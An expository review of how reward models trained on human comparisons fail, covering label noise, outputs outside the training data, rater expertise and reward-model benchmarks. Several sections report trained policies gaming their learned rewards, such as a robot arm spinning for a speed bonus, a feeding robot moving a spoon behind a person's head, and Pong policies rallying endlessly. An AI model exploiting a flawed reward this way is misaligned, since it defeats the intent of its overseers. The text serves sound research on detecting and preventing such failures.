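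The people who judge the final outputs should work under the same conditions as those who labeled the training data, including the time limit. They should compare a wrong output with a correct one, because a convincing wrong answer may be easier to catch beside a good one, and Wen and colleagues asked only whether single outputs were right. A second group could judge the same pairs without a time limit. If this group rejects wrong outputs that the first group approved, more time would have prevented the error. If it approves them too, the raters need better evidence or more expertise.

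## Situations outside the training data

A policy trained on human comparisons may produce outputs very different from the ones that were compared. These new outputs can be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, or unlike anything the rater has experience judging. "Out of distribution" usually refers to the first case, but people sometimes use it for the second too.

A situation can be outside the reward model's training data without being hard for raters to judge, and vice versa. A robot arm spinning at high speed may be absent from the training data, yet any rater can see that it isn't reaching its target. Questions about tax law may be common in the training data, but a rater who knows no tax law may be unable to judge them.

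### How a small fault becomes a large one

Suppose a reward model learns from a few wrong comparisons to add 0.01 for each unit of a robot arm's speed. If speeds in the training clips range from 0 to 10, the bonus never exceeds 0.1 in those clips and changes almost no comparison. A policy that learns to spin the arm at a speed of 1,000 gets a bonus of 10, which may be more than it could earn by doing the task.

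A rater's own error rate can rise sharply when the subject is unfamiliar. For example, a rater who chooses whichever answer sounds more expert might be right 90% of the time on everyday subjects, because bad answers tend to sound bad. On a specialized subject where every answer sounds expert, she might be right half the time, or less if the wrong answers sound more confident.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the problem on the reward model's side a generalization gap, meaning the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on outputs like those in its training data and how well it predicts them on outputs from the trained policy. A test on held-out comparisons measures only how well it predicts preferences on the first kind of output. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed set of responses can't in general show how a language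 model will do on the responses it generates itself.

### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. In their Atari runs, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that the policy's new behavior had enough weight. To test whether it mattered when comparisons were collected, they also trained policies with comparisons collected only at the start.

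In Pong, some of these policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern, apparently forever.

A synthetic oracle supplied the labels here, so no rater made a mistake. An untrained player misses most balls and rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. Correct labels on such clips train the reward model to penalize losing a point but provide little evidence that winning one is good. Under such a reward model, an endless rally is close to ideal. One way to correct this is to compare a clip of the rally with one in which the player scores, but the policy must first produce both.

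The new outputs also need labels from a reliable source. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) studies reward models that keep learning from the policy's own outputs. One method in its experiments takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the one it already scored higher. This adds the policy's outputs to the reward model's training data, but if the reward model overrates a trick, the method can reinforce the mistake.

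### High accuracy, poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of failure on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

The researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and made it act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced both good and bad behavior. They then used the true reward to label up to 52,326 pairs without errors, trained a reward model on those pairs, and trained a new policy against that model.

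| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy's success with learned reward | Policy's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad policy above the good one. The error was therefore in the learned reward, not in the reinforcement learning algorithm.

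The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far above any in that data. In Feeding, nearly all the training clips showed the spoon approaching from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

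### What label noise adds

Tien and colleagues then replaced the perfect labels with labels from four simulated raters (stochastic, mistaken, myopic and skipping) based on those in *B-Pref*. Their myopic rater gave each step 1% less weight than the next, compared with 10% less in *B-Pref*.

Reward models trained on noisy labels from the stochastic and skipping raters had at least as high a test accuracy as the one trained on the oracle's labels, but led to far worse policies. In one comparison, a reward model with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behavior than one with 0.985, so a developer who chose between them by validation accuracy would have picked the worse one. The more accurate model had also trained on more data, so accuracy wasn't the only difference between them.

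The stochastic rater mislabeled only 2.7% of the pairs in the medium-sized dataset and 2.9% in the large one. With these labels, more data seemed to make the policy worse.

A few labeling errors can matter because they can hide the evidence against a misleading feature. Suppose the faster option has the higher reward in 97% of 10,000 training pairs. A reward model that scored speed alone would be 97% accurate, and only the other 300 pairs could show that speed is the wrong thing to reward. A rater who mislabels 2.8% of all pairs makes 280 errors. With logistic noise, most of these errors fall on pairs whose rewards are nearly equal. The 300 pairs probably have nearly equal rewards too, because a feature that usually follows reward is most likely to depart from it when the difference in reward is small. If half the errors fall on these pairs, 140 of the 300 labels are wrong and nearly cancel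 the 160 correct ones. Test accuracy barely changes, because speed still predicts the other 97% of pairs.

The measurements in Feeding fit this explanation. The researchers used EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions, to compare each learned reward with the true one. On the training data, the reward learned from the stochastic rater was closer to the true reward than the one learned from the oracle (0.136, compared with 0.165). On the situations that came up during the policy's training, the stochastic rater's reward was farther away (0.164, compared with 0.130).

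The researchers also estimated how far the policy's behavior moved from the training data, using a symmetric version of the KL divergence. In Feeding, noise raised this divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 when the reward model received irrelevant features, such as joint angles, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. In Reacher, however, noise slightly reduced the divergence with the largest dataset.

The skipping rater, which doesn't answer when both clips are poor, shows that missing answers can harm a policy even if none of the given answers are wrong. It did no harm in *B-Pref*, possibly because those algorithms kept collecting comparisons as the policy improved. Here all the comparisons were collected before the policy was trained, so no later ones could fill in the missing answers about bad behavior.

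Missing inputs caused similar failures. When the Feeding reward model's inputs left out information about the food, the policy trained on it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the inputs included everything that mattered. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same missing inputs still succeeded 99% of the time when it was trained on the true reward.

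Two remedies failed. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Performance also stayed poor after 50 rounds of fresh comparisons, each using ten examples of the policy's latest behavior. The researchers describe this second test as preliminary, and its result contrasts with the Atari experiments, where fresh comparisons usually prevented persistent reward hacking. On a simulated running robot whose reward depends mostly on forward speed, the larger datasets did produce a learned reward that roughly matched the true one.

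### Raters on unfamiliar material

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how much expertise changes comparisons, using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of language model answers. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. In 2,885 cases, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. Even in these cases, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

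This doesn't prove that the crowdworkers lacked the expertise to judge these pairs. Ignoring ties, if all four people independently made random errors on about 18% of pairs, regardless of expertise, the two groups would choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, so their judgments are also an uncertain standard.

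Expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of the six language models in MultiPref because many of the differences between the labels canceled out. Jha suspects that the choice of raters would matter more for a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons, but did not train one to check.

Studies of emotional support provide clearer evidence of a shared bias. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers found strong signs of one kind of empathy, called interpretation, in 50% of the conversations in a public dataset, while experts found them in 20%. Random errors alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided difference.

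However, these were judgments of single conversations. The bias would affect comparisons only if crowdworkers overrated some responses more than others, for example because warm phrases impressed them more than they did the experts.

Experts are a better standard for some qualities than for others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support responses on three scales. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for "soothe", 0.69 for "reframe" and only 0.40 for "endorse". If an expert and an ordinary rater disagreed on "endorse", it would be hard to tell which of them was wrong.

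People may have to judge a familiar subject by an unfamiliar criterion. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well AI assistants' responses supported users' agency, meaning their control over their own decisions. Agreement between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers inspected cases where the crowdworkers and an AI judge disagreed, they usually sided with the AI. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time, but the study didn't separate these causes from real differences of opinion.

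The game Q\*bert allows a more direct comparison of people with an oracle. The one policy trained on human comparisons never passed the first level, but policies trained on the oracle's comparisons eventually did about as well as those trained on the game's score. The human comparisons therefore probably caused the failure.

Christiano and colleagues warned the contractors that short clips often don't show what a game is about, especially to someone who has never played it. They also asked the contractors to use the "can't tell" button only if they were truly confused. This keeps more comparisons, but some may be guesses by contractors who didn't understand the clips.

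### Benchmarks and the trained policy

Developers usually check a reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses in which the better response is known. Some benchmarks are designed to break patterns that the reward model may have learned in training. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which restyles weaker responses to look more polished. A reward model does well on it only if it gives more weight to substance than to style.

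*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from real conversations that had not appeared in other tests. For most prompts, the reward model must find the one correct response among four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, since guessing scores 25% with four responses and 50% with the original's two.

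The researchers then tested whether the benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions on mathematics, programming and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

Benchmark scores predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Most of the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similar policies, with averages near 60. But the policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. This happened even with some of the highest-scoring reward models.

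This difference probably arises because best-of-16 sampling only chooses among responses that the policy already produces, so few of them are unlike the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can make rare responses common.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a stark example. They compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response:

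| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasoning, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasoning, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Quality of the policy during training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. Lai and colleagues argue that the policy exploited the bad reasons behind RRM-32B's correct choices. For example, a reward model that prefers a sympathetic answer because of its bullet points can be right about that pair and still teach the policy to write bullet points. This resembles the robot arm's reward for speed. But the example involves only two reward models, and the same AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them.

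Accuracy also counts all errors as equally harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified type of policy, some errors are harmless and others help. For example, scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the policy from settling on that answer before it finds a better one.

Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives have little effect if training is short enough. But the longer the training, the rarer an answer must be for this guarantee to hold, so the policy can still learn to rely on a trick that was unlikely at first. In experiments with language models, accuracy measures that took harm into account usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though their correlation with it was sometimes weak.

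Errors on benchmarks for individual taste can also come from missing information about the user. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote one response that met a user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. The best reward model chose the right response at most about 76% of the time, depending on the subject. But in the main test the reward models received no information about the user, which caused part of their error. The researchers report that their benchmark predicted the quality of trained policies better than earlier benchmarks of personal preference did.

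Benchmarks can also miss faults in the labels. *Aligning to Illusions* found this with swapped answers, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports the same pattern on RewardBench.

### Generalization or human error?

When outputs are unfamiliar to the reward model, these tests tend to reveal more about how reward models generalize than about human judgment. The policies in the Pong and robot tasks failed even with perfect labels. A developer who finds strange behavior on new outputs therefore can't conclude that raters made mistakes.

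However, the noise experiments suggest that label errors and unfamiliar outputs can do more damage together than either alone. A test on familiar outputs may therefore miss label errors that matter a great deal later. Strange behavior is a good reason to recheck the comparisons behind it, especially those where a judge relying on the suspicious feature would choose the worse output.

The objection is weaker when the material is unfamiliar to the rater, because then the study is testing her own judgment. Even so, the study has to compare the same raters on familiar and unfamiliar material, or similar raters with and without experience. Otherwise, a difference between experts and crowdworkers could come from pay, care or taste.

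Separating the effects of label quality and unfamiliarity requires an experiment that varies each independently. Existing work has mostly changed one at a time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to label every pair but changed where the responses came from. A reward model trained on the policy's own responses led to a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for one trained on responses from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A difference in labelers can't explain the gap, but GPT-4.1 may have judged one set of responses more accurately than the other.

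A fuller experiment would use a task with a known score and collect two sets of pairs, one from the untrained policy and one from policies at every stage of training. An oracle and human raters would both label all the pairs. Researchers would then train a reward model on each of the four combinations, using the same number of comparisons, and train several policies against each. Suppose the policies had these average scores:

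| Labels | Pairs from every stage | Pairs from the start only |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 90 | 70 |
| Human raters | 85 | 40 |

In this invented example, human errors lower the score by 5 points when the pairs cover every stage, and limited coverage lowers it by 20 points when the labels are perfect. If the two effects added up, the last score would be 65. It is 40, so the combination lowers the score by another 25 points.

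The raters might also find one set of pairs harder to judge. Researchers should therefore count the raters' errors on each set and create a third kind of label by randomly flipping the oracle's answers at the same rate. If these labels do less harm than the human ones, the pattern of human errors matters as well as their number.

To test whether raters make errors because a task is unfamiliar to them, researchers could randomly choose half of the raters to practice it first, then have everyone judge the same pairs under the same time limit. Some of the pairs should come from a task that all the raters already know. If practice reduces errors only on the new task, unfamiliarity is a likely cause. If it reduces errors on both, the practice may have made raters more careful.
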